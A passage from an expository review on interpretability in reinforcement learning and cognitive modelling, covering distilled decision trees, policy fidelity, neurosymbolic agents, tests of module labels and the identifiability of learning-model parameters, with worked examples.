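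Some changes that make a policy easier for people to follow make no difference to a computer, or make the policy score worse on measures of size. Renaming a variable from "s[1]" to "velocity" makes a program easier to read but larger in bytes. People find it easier to compare 1 with 2 than 8,493.874 with 14,173.283, but a processor makes both comparisons about equally quickly.

### Studies with human readers

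According to Kohler and colleagues, earlier user studies show that people find decision trees easier to understand than models built on equations, including linear models, oblique trees and networks. Several of the works they cite concern classifiers, such as models that predict what a protein does. The ranking may not apply to policies because a policy, unlike a classifier, acts repeatedly, and its earlier actions affect what it faces next. If the ranking does carry over, the standard cognitive models are not in the format people find easiest, because the delta rule and the softmax are equations.

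In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) tested readers on a policy that plays Ms. Pac-Man. They extended SILVER, an earlier method for turning a network into a readable policy. The network compresses the screen image into 16 numbered features. For each situation, the researchers calculated Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributed to the chosen action, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. They sorted the situations into nine clusters, one per action, and found a borderline situation for each pair of clusters, 36 in all. The network labeled each of these with the action it would take, and the researchers fitted a decision tree to the labels.

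The study had 30 participants, all with training in reinforcement learning. They saw the tree and a game situation, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. One path in the tree goes as follows:

- Is feature 12 at most 14,173.283? It is 8,493.874, so go left.
- Is feature 4 at most 2,304.729? It is 530.958, so go left.
- Is feature 2 at most 6,694.608? It is 5,753.206, so go left and choose action 7.

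Qian and Zhao measured how often participants matched the tree's output and how long they took. After four trials, participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The design also had participants rate pairs of game clips by trust, with one clip played by the original network and the other by a readable policy.

All participants in the comprehension task worked with the same tree, and none tried the task with an equation, a larger tree or a network. Without such a baseline, the task cannot establish the paper's conclusion that its method substantially improves people's understanding of the agent. A correct answer shows that a person can compare a few pairs of numbers, which they can do without knowing what feature 12 means.

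*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) repeated the design with 50 participants and a new distillation method. The four questions it lists give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, which are the features on the path above. The new tree, however, begins with feature 13 and a threshold of 0.81. The participants therefore seem to have worked with the older tree, and their answers may not apply to the new one. Both papers propose comparing different kinds of readable model as future work.

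Neither study compared a symbolic model with a small network in forward simulation. In such a test of cognitive models, participants would also need to follow the model over a series of trials, because an error in one update carries over into later ones. With a learning rate of 0.3, each update to an option's value removes only 30% of the error in it, so about a third of the error remains after three more updates.

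### A language model as the reader

*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) uses language models in place of human readers. One model describes a program in ordinary language, and a second tries to reconstruct the program from that description alone. The LINT score is the similarity between the original program and the reconstruction. The idea is that a program is interpretable if a reader can describe it well enough for someone else to rebuild it.

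To test the score, the researchers obfuscated programs, deliberately making the code hard to read without changing what it does. They assumed this made the programs less interpretable, and LINT scores fell as expected, both for ordinary programming problems and for policies. The test shows that the score detects one drastic form of unreadability. No people took part, so it does not show whether the score would rank two tidy programs as a person would.

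The score could differ from a human reader's judgment for several reasons. A language model can process hundreds of lines at once and reproduce constants such as 14,173.283, while a person loses track. A description that restated the code line by line would allow a good reconstruction without any grasp of the strategy, so the method depends on excluding such descriptions. The second model might also write a program that behaves identically but looks different, which a measure of code similarity could penalize. The score also depends on the pair of models as well as the program, and a more capable pair might reconstruct code that no human reader can follow. Kohler and colleagues object that querying language models is too inefficient for experiments with tens of thousands of policies.

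### How large a program can get

A program with more rules can usually imitate a complicated policy more closely. Hu and colleagues derive a bound on how far their scheduling programs fall short of the best possible policy. The bound shrinks exponentially as the program gets deeper, but the number of conditions can grow exponentially too. A full program of depth 10 with five summaries per condition needs at most 50 multiplications for one decision, but a person reading the whole program would have to read 1,023 conditions containing 6,138 numbers. The programs guaranteed to come close to the best policy are therefore much longer than the five-line example.

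In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) argue that symbolic policies become unreadable when they must choose every low-level action, such as each movement of a joystick. Their system, NEXUS, uses rules only for larger decisions. In Seaquest, the game where all the policies of Kohler and colleagues failed, the rules choose between skills such as shooting an enemy and surfacing for oxygen. A separate neural network carries out each skill. A language model helps write the rules and define the reward used to train each skill.

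In the fully symbolic version, no two rules can apply at once, so a reader can trace every choice of skill to exactly one rule. But the rules must then set in advance which danger takes priority when, for example, the submarine is low on oxygen and an enemy is close, and their conditions get longer as such cases multiply. In another version, several rules can apply at once, and a network chooses among the skills they allow. These rules stay short, but they no longer determine which skill is chosen.

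Either way, a reader may learn why the submarine surfaces without learning how it steers. The hybrid cognitive models of Eckstein and colleagues, which place networks inside separate modules, make a similar trade-off. Whether this is enough depends on whether the behaviour of interest arises in the readable part of the model or inside a network. A psychologist who wants to know how a reward changes a preference would learn little from a readable rule if a network computes the update.

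### How far a copy explains the original

A person who has followed a distilled tree has followed the tree's computation. This tells them about the original network only in situations where the two choose the same action. Researchers measure the overlap as fidelity:

F = (1/|S|) Σ 1{π_copy(s) = π_original(s)}, with the sum running over all situations s in S

The term inside the sum is 1 if the copy and the original choose the same action and 0 otherwise, so F is the share of tested situations in which they agree. A copy needs high fidelity to explain the original's behaviour, but high fidelity doesn't guarantee that it works the way the original does, as in Rudin's re-arrest example.

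Fidelity also counts trivial and critical decisions equally. In one test by Qian and colleagues, a tree matched a LunarLander network's choice in 78.0% of situations but earned only 45.6% of its reward. A logistic regression, which calculates a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities, matched the network in 73.0% of situations and earned 198.4% of its reward. Qian and Zhao report a tree that played the game RoadRunner better than the original network but matched its choice in only 54.7% of situations. Such a tree may be the better policy, but a reader who used it to predict the network's choices would be wrong about almost half of them.

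Disagreements also add up over an episode. If a copy agreed with the original 78% of the time and its disagreements fell at random, it would match ten decisions in a row only about 8% of the time. In practice, one wrong action can lead to situations the original never met. Qian and colleagues train their copies on situations the original network visits, as in behavioural cloning, which may partly explain why fidelity and reward diverge.

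A perfect score can also be uninformative. In two of the Atari tests, the original network took the same action in every recorded situation. For Ms. Pac-Man, it took action 8 in all 173,506 situations, so the distilled tree contained no conditions, only the instruction to take action 8. Anyone can follow this policy, but it matches the network perfectly only because the network had stopped responding to the game.

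A readable copy's form can also prevent it from closely matching the original network. Qian and colleagues tried a single linear equation whose output they rounded to the number of an action. This takes less work than scoring each action separately, but it treats action 7 as lying between actions 6 and 8, even though the numbers are only labels. In RoadRunner, which has 18 actions, the equation earned almost no reward, while trees earned about as much as the networks they copied.

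A diagram may show only part of a faithful tree. Qian and colleagues cut the trees in their diagrams to a depth of three to keep them legible, but calculate fidelity and reward from the full trees. A reader can follow every step in such a diagram and still predict the wrong action, because the full tree may contain further tests below that depth.

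## Whether symbols and modules mean what their labels say

In the Ms. Pac-Man experiments, readers could follow a path through the tree without knowing what feature 12 was. Cognitive modellers avoid this problem by naming their variables and modules, but a name can be wrong. A variable called "ball position" should track the ball's position, and a module called "planning" should do planning. The most direct test is to change or remove the named part and check that the labelled function changes and the others don't.

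### Rules whose utilities come from reward

Cognitive architectures are programs meant to model the mind as a whole rather than behaviour in a single task. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) names Soar and ACT-R among the successful ones and lists their usual parts: working memory, long-term memory, perception and motor control. Both use if-then rules to store knowledge of how to act. Several rules often match the same situation, and the program can use past rewards to choose between them.

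ACT-R, developed by John Anderson and colleagues, gives each rule a number called its utility. It adds random noise to the utilities of the rules that match and picks the rule with the highest result. It then uses the delta rule to update that rule's utility, as the bandit model does for the value of the option it chose.

Suppose a pupil has two rules for solving equations. The first is to guess a number and check it, and its utility is 2.0. The second is to undo the operations one at a time, and its utility is 1.5. The learning rate is 0.2, and a failure gets a reward of 0. One failed guess lowers the utility of guessing to 1.6, and another lowers it to 1.28. The second rule's utility stays at 1.5 because the pupil hasn't used it. If we ignore the noise, the pupil guesses on the first two equations and undoes the operations on the third.

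A reader can still see when each rule applies and what it does. But the model chooses between rules based on its reward history, so the rules alone no longer determine its behaviour. If the first guess had earned a reward of 3, the utility would have risen to 2.2. A failure would then have lowered it only to 1.76, and the model would have kept guessing.

The utility is also harder to interpret than its name suggests, because a small reward that comes quickly and a large one that comes slowly can produce the same value. ACT-R reduces the reward by the number of seconds between using a rule and receiving the reward. A rule used one second before a reward of 3 and a rule used eight seconds before a reward of 10 therefore both approach a utility of 2.

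Soar similarly uses reward to adjust numerical preferences for the actions that its rules propose. CLARION, which Ron Sun developed, combines explicit rules with a neural network that learns from reward. It can turn an action that worked for the network into a new rule, and both the rules and the network can contribute to a choice. A readable rule in CLARION may therefore account for only part of a decision.

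In all three architectures, the program carries out its explicit rules exactly as written, so their meaning inside the model is clear. Whether the pupil has these rules is an empirical question. In the example, the utility belongs to the rule and not to a particular equation, so failed guesses on hard equations should make the pupil stop guessing on easy ones too, even where a guess would work. If the pupil kept guessing on easy equations, they would not be using the rules as the modeller wrote them.

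### Symbols supplied by a neural network

Someone has to decide what counts as an "equation" in such a model, and it is usually the modeller. Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016), in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, object that handwritten symbols are "parasitic on meanings in the heads of their designers". They proposed that a neural network should learn the symbols from raw images and pass them to a symbolic part that chooses actions. (They call the network the "back end", although it comes first.)

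Their prototype plays a simple game in which a plus sign moves around a screen, gaining a point for each cross it touches and losing one for each circle. It works as follows:

1. A small network learns to compress and reconstruct 5,000 random images of game objects.
2. The program finds the places where the network responds most strongly and treats each as an object. Objects that produce similar responses get the same type.
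3. It tracks objects from frame to frame, using their distance, type and number of neighbours.
4. For each pair of object types, it learns a separate table of values for the four moves, based on the objects' relative positions.
5. It adds up the values from all the relevant tables and makes the move with the highest total.

If the agent moves up towards a cross, a reader can find the table for plus signs and crosses and see that it gives "up" a high value. The tables also helped the agent generalize. When objects appeared in random places, about 70% of those it collected were crosses, while a standard deep network that learned from pixels stayed at about 50%, which is chance. On a fixed grid, however, the deep network reached 100% and the agent remained at about 70%.

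The step that creates the types remains opaque. The program treats two objects as the same type if the difference between the network's responses falls below a threshold, which the researchers set by hand. If the threshold were too loose, crosses and circles would become one type. With equal numbers of each, touching an object of this type would earn zero on average, and the table would contain values near zero. The table would still be readable, but no one could tell from it that the type mixed good objects with bad ones.

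Later systems use richer images and face the same problem on a larger scale. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) replaced a perfect list of the objects on the screen with the output of a learned detector. In Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth, the agent could still match one that had the perfect list. In Boxing, the agent played poorly because the detector was too inaccurate. The paper notes that errors can accumulate when one module feeds another. For example, if a detector independently misses each of two objects in 5% of frames, the distance between them is unavailable in almost 10% of frames.

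Errors in the symbols also carry over into explanations. In *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to describe a policy that works on learned coordinates. Its description of a Pong decision was right about the ball's movement but wrong about the agent's paddle, and the researchers suspect this was because the predicted coordinates had fluctuated.

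Making logic learnable creates another problem. The condition in a rule such as "if the temperature is above 20°C, turn on the air conditioner" is either true or false, which leaves no room for the small adjustments that networks need. Graf and Emami (2024), in *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks*, study decision trees that replace each yes-or-no test with a graded one:

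p = σ(γ(w·x − c))

Here x contains the inputs, w their weights, c the threshold and γ the sharpness of the test, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. At 21°C, with a threshold of 20 and γ = 1, the tree gives 73% of the weight to the "hot" branch and 27% to the other. With γ = 10, almost all of it goes to "hot". Each test can also use every input, so after training, a test that began as "hot" may depend partly on the price of electricity.

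Graf and Emami also describe networks whose units begin as logical operations. A unit for "cold AND rainy" can learn from examples to ignore the rain, so that it computes only "cold" but is still labelled AND. Graf and Emami conclude that, in these methods, the more learnable a representation is, the less interpretable it becomes.

### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

A symbol can have an accurate name and still play an unexpected role in the policy. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found an example in SCoBots, agents that base all their decisions on named concepts. An extractor first lists the objects on the screen with their positions and other properties. Fixed functions then calculate relations between objects, such as vertical distance. A small network learns from reward to choose actions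 based on these concepts, and the researchers distil it into a decision tree.

In Pong, the researchers found that a decision path in the tree compared the height of the agent's paddle with the height of the opponent's, although we would expect a good player to watch the ball. They then discovered that the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a short delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996, so the agent could estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

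To test this, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The ball was still visible, but the agent's score dropped to about the level of random play. Deep networks trained on pixels failed in the same way. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which could play both versions of the game.

The variable "opponent height" was correctly named, but the policy used it as a substitute for the ball's position. The researchers formed this hypothesis by reading the tree and confirmed it by hiding the opponent. Highlighting the image regions that mattered most to the deep networks had been less informative. Both paddles and the ball were highlighted, so the networks seemed to be playing sensibly.

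The problem was already partly known when Delfosse and colleagues called it previously unknown. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) used such highlighting on a Pong network and concluded that it had overfitted to its opponent. They noticed that the ball had little influence on the network while it prepared a shot, and attributed this to the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues later identified the specific variable and showed what happened without it.

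The named inputs may have mattered more than the tree. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained a neural network on a version of Pong with six named inputs and pruned its weak connections. The remaining network was strongly connected to the opponent's position, so its reliance on that input was visible without a tree. They already knew of the earlier finding, so this is weaker evidence that a reader would have spotted the problem unprompted. Luo and colleagues also found that their agent's decisions were more sensitive to the opponent's paddle than to the ball.

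Delfosse and colleagues read object positions from the game's memory, which is almost error-free. They simulated a worse detector by dropping 5% of objects and adding noise to the positions. Agents that kept the small network instead of the tree learned about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo. This is encouraging, but random noise is easier to handle than a detector that consistently mistakes one object for another.

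Named concepts also don't ensure that an agent learns the strategy a person would. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on modified Atari games, most of them easier than the originals, such as a road-crossing game in which the cars stand still. People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games in the human study, while the deep networks lost much of their score on most of them. SCoBots lost the least, with an average drop of about 20% across a larger set of variations. Changes of colour had little effect on agents that worked with lists of objects, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops, since such agents can still depend on a coincidence between two named objects.

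### The planning weight in the two-step task

Psychologists face the same problem when they name a component of a learning model and then estimate how much each person uses it. A well-known example is the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011). A participant first chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to, say, a green screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and option B does the reverse. On the second screen, the participant makes another choice, which may earn a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly, so the participant has to keep learning.

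The standard analysis assumes that people combine two ways of valuing the first choice. Model-free learning raises the value of whatever option preceded a reward. Model-based learning, or planning, learns the value of each screen and works out which option is more likely to lead to the better one. The weight w combines them:

Q(a) = w × Q_planning(a) + (1 − w) × Q_model-free(a)

The parameter w ranges from 0, for a person who repeats what was rewarded, to 1, for a person who plans, and researchers read values in between as a mixture of the two.

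The two methods make different predictions after rare transitions. Suppose a participant chooses A, reaches the blue screen through a rare transition and wins. Model-free learning favours A because choosing it led to a reward, whereas planning favours B because B usually leads to the blue screen. A mixture of the two should therefore show some general tendency to repeat rewarded choices, but a weaker one after rare transitions.

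In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), Feher da Silva and Hare argue that pure planners can produce the same pattern if they misunderstand the task. Some of their simulated planners learned more from an outcome after a common transition than after a rare one. The table illustrates the effect with a simplified calculation in which each screen has a single option with a starting value of 0.5, and both model-free values also start at 0.5. It lists how much each learner prefers A to B after choosing A. The first two learners have a learning rate of 0.5, while the last uses 0.8 after common transitions and 0.2 after rare ones.

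| Outcome after choosing A | Model-free learner | Standard planner | Planner who discounts rare transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.16 |
| Rare transition, reward | +0.25 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Common transition, no reward | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Rare transition, no reward | −0.25 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The standard planner is no more likely to repeat A after a reward than after no reward when we average over common and rare transitions. The last planner is more likely to repeat it after a reward, which looks like model-free learning. A mixture of the first two learners, with w of about 0.81 and an inverse temperature 24% higher than the last planner's, would produce the same choice probabilities as that planner in all four cases. A researcher who fitted this mixture would conclude that about a fifth of the person's valuation was model-free, even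 though the person only plans.

The two accounts can make different predictions over later trials, so researchers may be able to tell them apart by including the mistaken planner in the comparison. The standard analysis omits this planner, and its label for 1 − w depends on the assumption that everyone who plans has the same correct picture of the task.

Feher da Silva and Hare also found that people given more detailed instructions made mostly model-based choices, with little if any simple model-free influence. They found evidence that many participants misunderstood the task in important ways. A low w may still be a useful measure of how people differ, but it could reflect confusion about the task instead of habit. This matters for studies that use w to link compulsive behaviour to a lack of planning.

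### Whether separate parts of a network specialise

In the two-step model, the researcher decides what each component does before fitting it. A neural network may have separate parts without separate functions. It is structurally modular if its units form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. It is functionally modular if different groups do different things. A diagram of the connections shows only structural modularity.

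Csordás and colleagues (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, identified the weights a function needs by freezing a trained network and learning a mask that switches individual weights on or off. If a network used one module for one function, the same weights should stay on wherever the function is needed. They found that common networks often don't reuse weights in this way. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that separating a small network into parts was generally not enough to make the parts specialise unless the separation was extreme. Specialisation also required an environment with separable features and was more likely when the network had few resources.

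*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes a training method in which groups of neurons compete for inputs. It reports that the groups come to respond to different classes of input, with almost no loss of accuracy. It also notes that forcing the weights into clusters can reduce accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles. But a correlation between a group and a class of inputs is only initial evidence of the group's role, because a group can respond to a class without affecting the network's output.

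Soligo and colleagues developed a procedure for policies trained with reinforcement learning that creates modules, detects them and then tests what they do. They used small grid worlds in which an agent has to reach a key or avoid moving obstacles. The procedure gives each neuron a position in space and adds a cost to every connection:

cost = λ × log((d − 0.95)|w| + 1)

Here d is the length of the connection, w its weight, and λ the strength of the penalty. Between neighbouring layers, d ranges from 1 to about 1.41, so the penalty on a weight of 2 is about seven times as large for the longest connection as for the shortest. During training, the procedure also swaps the positions of neurons when this reduces the total penalty. It later removes very weak connections and trains the network further without the penalty.

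An algorithm then divides the network into groups based on the weights. For each group, the researchers calculated its isolation:

I = internal weight / (internal weight + weight crossing the boundary)

A group with 9 units of weight inside it and 1 crossing its boundary has an isolation of 0.9. The researchers also grouped neurons by how strongly their activity was correlated, and measured how well this grouping matched the one based on weights. A score of 1 means the groupings are identical, and a score near 0 means they match no better than chance.

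With the weakest penalty, groups of neurons were already fairly isolated, with an average score of 0.775, but their match with groups that were active together was only 0.237. With the strongest penalty, isolation was 0.949 and the match was 0.825. The researchers consider the match less reliable for weakly penalised networks, but the gap between the two scores in those networks is still a reason for caution about inferring function from a wiring diagram.

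At the point where the modules emerged, the success rate fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two tasks with obstacles, and by 0.8% in the task with keys. The networks also shrank by about 90% or more, which makes them easier to read whether or not their modules have clear functions.

### Removing one part at a time

A test of a module's label has to isolate that module. *Interpretable by Design* (Zakershahrak, 2025) describes a network with separate parts for different questions, such as which squares an agent can reach, how long a path is and which of two goals is better. Removing the specialised parts lowered accuracy on all three kinds of question and reduced the agent's reward. Because the parts were removed together, this result shows that they help, but not that each one does the job in its name.

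The same study also shows that a module can answer questions correctly without explaining the agent's behaviour. A network trained only on questions identified reachable squares almost perfectly, but its policy made poor use of this knowledge and earned a return of 0.31, compared with 0.89 for a network trained only to act.

The result of removing a module also depends on whether the rest of the model can adapt. In the hybrid models of Eckstein and colleagues, a researcher could set the action module's output to zero and keep everything else fixed. The tendency to repeat choices regardless of reward should then disappear, while the response to reward stays the same. If the researcher refitted the model after removing the module, the reward module might produce some of that repetition, and the researcher would learn less about what the action module had been doing.

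Soligo and colleagues tested their modules one at a time, without retraining. They disabled a module by setting its parameters to −50, then ran the agent for 10,000 episodes. Each module appeared to control movement along one axis, such as left and right. The table compares the share of moves along that axis, and the share of episodes that succeeded, before and after they disabled the module.

| Task and penalty | Axis of the disabled module | Share of moves along the axis | Success rate |
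|---|---|---|---|
| Key, strong | up/down | 51.0% → 2.4% | 94% → 35% |
| Key, strong | left/right | 49.0% → 3.0% | 94% → 39% |
| Key, weak | up/down | 50.1% → 4.8% | 99% → 40% |
| Key, weak | left/right | 49.9% → 28.0% | 99% → 16% |
| 3D obstacles | forward/backward | 36.1% → 6.3% | 77% → 40% |
| 3D obstacles | left/right | 42.6% → 6.2% | 77% → 45% |
| 3D obstacles | up/down | 21.3% → 6.0% | 77% → 53% |

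Tests of the modules' named functions largely support their labels. In the strongly penalised networks, disabling a module almost eliminated movement along its axis, and disabling another module affected a different axis. The functions were less clearly separated in the weakly penalised network. With the left-right module disabled, 28% of the agent's moves were still to the left or right, although these moves almost never reached the key.

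The evidence that the other functions stayed intact is weaker. Soligo and colleagues conclude that the remaining modules could still make decisions, since the share of moves that ended in failure didn't increase in the obstacle tasks. But the agent also took many more moves per episode. In the 3D task, the published percentages imply that disabling the forward/backward module lengthened the average episode from about 2.6 moves to about 25. The failure rate per move fell, while the share of episodes that ended without success rose from 23% to 60%.

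Some of these failures are unavoidable, since an agent that can't move forward will never reach a goal in front of it. A stricter test would use only episodes that don't require the disabled function. For example, a researcher could place the key directly above the agent, disable the left/right module, and check whether the agent reaches the key as often as before.

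## Whether behaviour determines the model and its parameters

Soligo and colleagues could disable part of a network and see what the agent stopped doing. Psychologists can't set a person's learning rate to zero, so they infer it by fitting a model to the person's choices. This works only if other parameter values, or other models, would have made those choices clearly less likely. A model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameter values, and standard learning models often aren't identifiable from a few hundred choices per person.

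### Two settings with nearly the same predictions

Suppose again that options A and B both start at 0.5, and a person chooses A and wins. A learner with a learning rate of 0.3 and an inverse temperature of 3 raises Q(A) to 0.65. A learner with a learning rate of 0.15 and an inverse temperature of 6 raises it only to 0.575 but responds twice as strongly to any difference between Q(A) and Q(B), so both learners choose A again with probability 0.611. If they choose A again and win nothing, their probabilities of choosing it a third time fall to 0.466 and 0.483.

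Rewriting the equations shows why the two are so hard to tell apart. Let D be the inverse temperature times the difference between Q(A) and Q(B). As long as the person keeps choosing A, B stays at 0.5, and each reward r changes D as follows:

D becomes (1 − α)D + αβ(r − 0.5)

The probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−D)). The product αβ determines how far one outcome shifts the next choice, and it is 0.9 for both learners. Apart from this product, the learning rate appears only in (1 − α), the share of the earlier shift that remains after a new outcome. This share is 70% for one learner and 85% for the other, so their choices differ only when outcomes before the latest one still affect the choice.

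| Outcomes so far, always choosing A | Probability of A with α = 0.3, β = 3 | Probability of A with α = 0.15, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One win | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| A win, then a loss | 0.466 | 0.483 |
| Five wins | 0.777 | 0.841 |
| Ten wins | 0.811 | 0.918 |

If the first setting is the true one, a researcher would need about 3,500 choices made after a win and a loss for its log-likelihood to exceed the other setting's by 2 points on average. About 35 choices made after ten wins in a row would be enough. But a machine that pays out 70% of the time produces such a run less than 3% of the time, and these runs are even rarer when the good and bad options keep swapping.

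A fitted "learning rate" is therefore ambiguous. A single win changes both people's behaviour equally, even though the first person's learning rate is twice the second's. They differ in how long the win continues to influence them. A researcher who had only the choice after the first win and assumed that β was 3 for everyone would estimate a learning rate of 0.3 for both.

### Parameter recovery and model recovery

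Researchers can check whether an experiment is able to separate such settings. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, which concerns a test of implicit attitudes, describes parameter recovery in four steps:

1. Fit the model to real participants' responses to obtain realistic parameter values.
2. Use the model with these values to simulate responses.
3. Fit the model to the simulated responses.
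4. Compare the new estimates with the values used in the simulation.

In *Artificial neural networks for model identification and parameter estimation*, Rmus, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested parameter recovery for a four-parameter learning model on a task in which the better option changes. They used a standard method that combines the likelihood with assumptions about which parameter values are plausible. The rank correlation between true and estimated values was 0.90 for the inverse temperature and 0.88 for the learning rate after unrewarded choices, but only 0.53 for the learning rate after rewarded choices. A researcher who ranked people by this last estimate would often get the order wrong, even if the model described them perfectly.

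Model recovery tests whether a model comparison can identify the model that generated the data. Researchers simulate many datasets from each candidate model, fit every candidate to every dataset, and count how often each model is selected. *The value of confidence*, a study of learning without external feedback, reports both the probability that the comparison selects the model that generated the data and the probability that a selected model is the true source.

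The probability that a model is selected when it generated the data can differ considerably from the probability that it generated the data when it is selected. Suppose researchers simulate 100 datasets from a delta-rule model and 100 from a version with an added tendency to repeat choices. Model comparison selects the simpler model for 90 of its own datasets and 40 of the others. Its recovery rate is 90%, but when it is selected, the chance that it generated the data is only 90 out of 130, or 69%. The 69% figure assumes that both kinds of learner are equally common.

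Mistakes of this kind are most likely when one model contains another. Rmus and colleagues found that they confused two such models mainly when the simulated tendency to repeat choices was close to zero, which makes the models' predictions almost the same. The choice of score also matters. Collins found through model recovery that the BIC penalised complexity too heavily for her models, so she used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds 2 points per parameter regardless of the number of choices.

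Passing either test shows only that the method works if one of the candidate models is true. The simulated choices come from those models, so the tests cannot show whether real people do something the models leave out.

### When the model leaves something out

Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, simulated learners on two tasks and then fitted a model that assumes a fixed learning rate. Some learners did use a fixed rate, while others adjusted theirs, correcting their expectations much more after surprisingly large errors. In one task, the learner predicts the next number in a series whose average occasionally jumps. In the other, the learner chooses among four options whose chances of reward change without warning.

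More adaptive learners had lower typical learning rates, because the jumps were rare, but their fitted rates were higher. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a person's prediction is off by 2 on nine trials, and they correct a tenth of the error each time. On the tenth trial the average has jumped, their prediction is off by 20, and they correct nine tenths of the error. Their average learning rate is 0.18, but the single rate that best reproduces all ten corrections, measured by squared error, is 0.83, because the one large correction dominates the fit.

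The inverse temperature was also biased. In the simplified example, a fixed rate of 0.83 predicts a correction of 1.67 after an error of 2, but the person made a correction of 0.2. When a model can't account for such a mismatch, the fit treats it as randomness and lowers the inverse temperature. In the simulations, the fitted inverse temperature fell as the learners became more adaptive, although their choices were no more random, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that they were exploring more. Choices also looked too random when Nassar and Gold fitted a fully adaptive model to learners with fixed rates.

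The usual checks did little to reveal the bias. The fixed-rate model beat random choice on both AIC and BIC, but random choice is a weak baseline, and the confidence intervals looked similar whether or not the estimates were biased. Comparing the model with an adaptive one might have exposed the problem, though researchers can include only the factors they have thought of. Nassar and Gold add that the fixed-rate model can score similarly for a fixed-rate learner who explores a lot and an adaptive learner who explores little, so the score does not show whose parameters are trustworthy.

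They also looked for poor predictions just after a jump. This check exposed the missing factor in the number task but not in the four-option task, where choices give only indirect evidence of what a learner expects. They recommend tasks that measure expectations directly, such as the number task, where a researcher can calculate the learning rate on every trial by dividing the change in the prediction by the error.

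Besides adaptive learning, a model may omit people's tendency to repeat choices, which Collins notes can look like a difference between the learning rates for rewarded and unrewarded outcomes. Someone who repeats choices out of inertia often stays with an option after a loss, and a model without inertia can fit this behaviour with a low learning rate for losses. People may also keep richer memories than a single value per option, as Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) report. If they do, every learning rate estimated with a simple delta rule could be biased in this way.

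### The same people in three tasks

If a learning rate is a property of a person, it should be similar when the same person does a different learning task. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, tested this with 291 people aged 8 to 30, who completed three tasks in one session:

- In the butterfly task, participants learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. Correct choices earned a reward 70% of the time and incorrect ones 30%.
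- The box task had two boxes and unannounced swaps, like the one Cohen and colleagues describe. The correct box held a coin 75% of the time.
- In the picture task, participants learned which of three buttons went with each of two to five pictures. The feedback was always accurate.

The researchers selected the best-fitting model for each task. The average learning rate after a reward was 0.77 in the box task, 0.22 in the butterfly task and 0.07 in the picture task. Estimates varied more between tasks than between people within a task, so learning rates from different tasks can't be compared directly.

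People could still keep their rank order across tasks. To test this, the researchers predicted each parameter in one task from the same parameter in another, controlling for age. The table lists the regression coefficients, where zero means no relationship and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

| Parameter | Butterflies and boxes | Butterflies and pictures | Boxes and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
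| Randomness of choices | 0.28* | 0.19* | 0.04 |
| Learning rate after a reward | 0.13* | 0.23* | −0.07 |
| Learning rate after no reward | – | – | −0.12 |
| Forgetting | – | 0.10 | – |

Randomness and the learning rate after a reward carried over between the butterfly task and each of the others, but not between the box and picture tasks, which had less in common. The learning rate after no reward did not carry over, and its relationship with age reversed between the box task, where it was lowest at about 13 to 15, and the picture task, where it rose until early adulthood. Eckstein and colleagues attribute this to the feedback. An empty box does not always mean that the choice was wrong, but an error in the picture task does, so participants benefit from learning from it immediately.

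Noisy estimates could also make parameters agree weakly across tasks. To rule this out, the researchers simulated people who used identical parameters in all three tasks and ran the same analysis. In most comparisons, the simulated people's estimates agreed more closely across tasks than the real people's did. The exceptions were the learning rate after a reward, compared between the butterfly and box tasks, and randomness, compared between the butterfly and picture tasks.

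Every parameter in the box task's model except the learning rate after a reward helped predict the butterfly task's learning rate after a reward. Two working-memory parameters from the picture task also predicted it, which suggests that the butterfly learning rate partly measured memory. In both the butterfly and box tasks, however, the learning rate after a reward reflected how often people repeated a rewarded choice. The parameter may therefore summarise the same behaviour in each task even when different processes produce it.

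The models had different parameters, which complicates the comparison. In the reviews published with *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, reviewers asked whether the results would hold if every model had the same parameters, and objected that the parameters that did generalize deserved more weight. Both points are reasonable, and the results for randomness in particular are hard to reconcile with the view that parameters describe only the task.

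### Working memory and habit in place of reward learning

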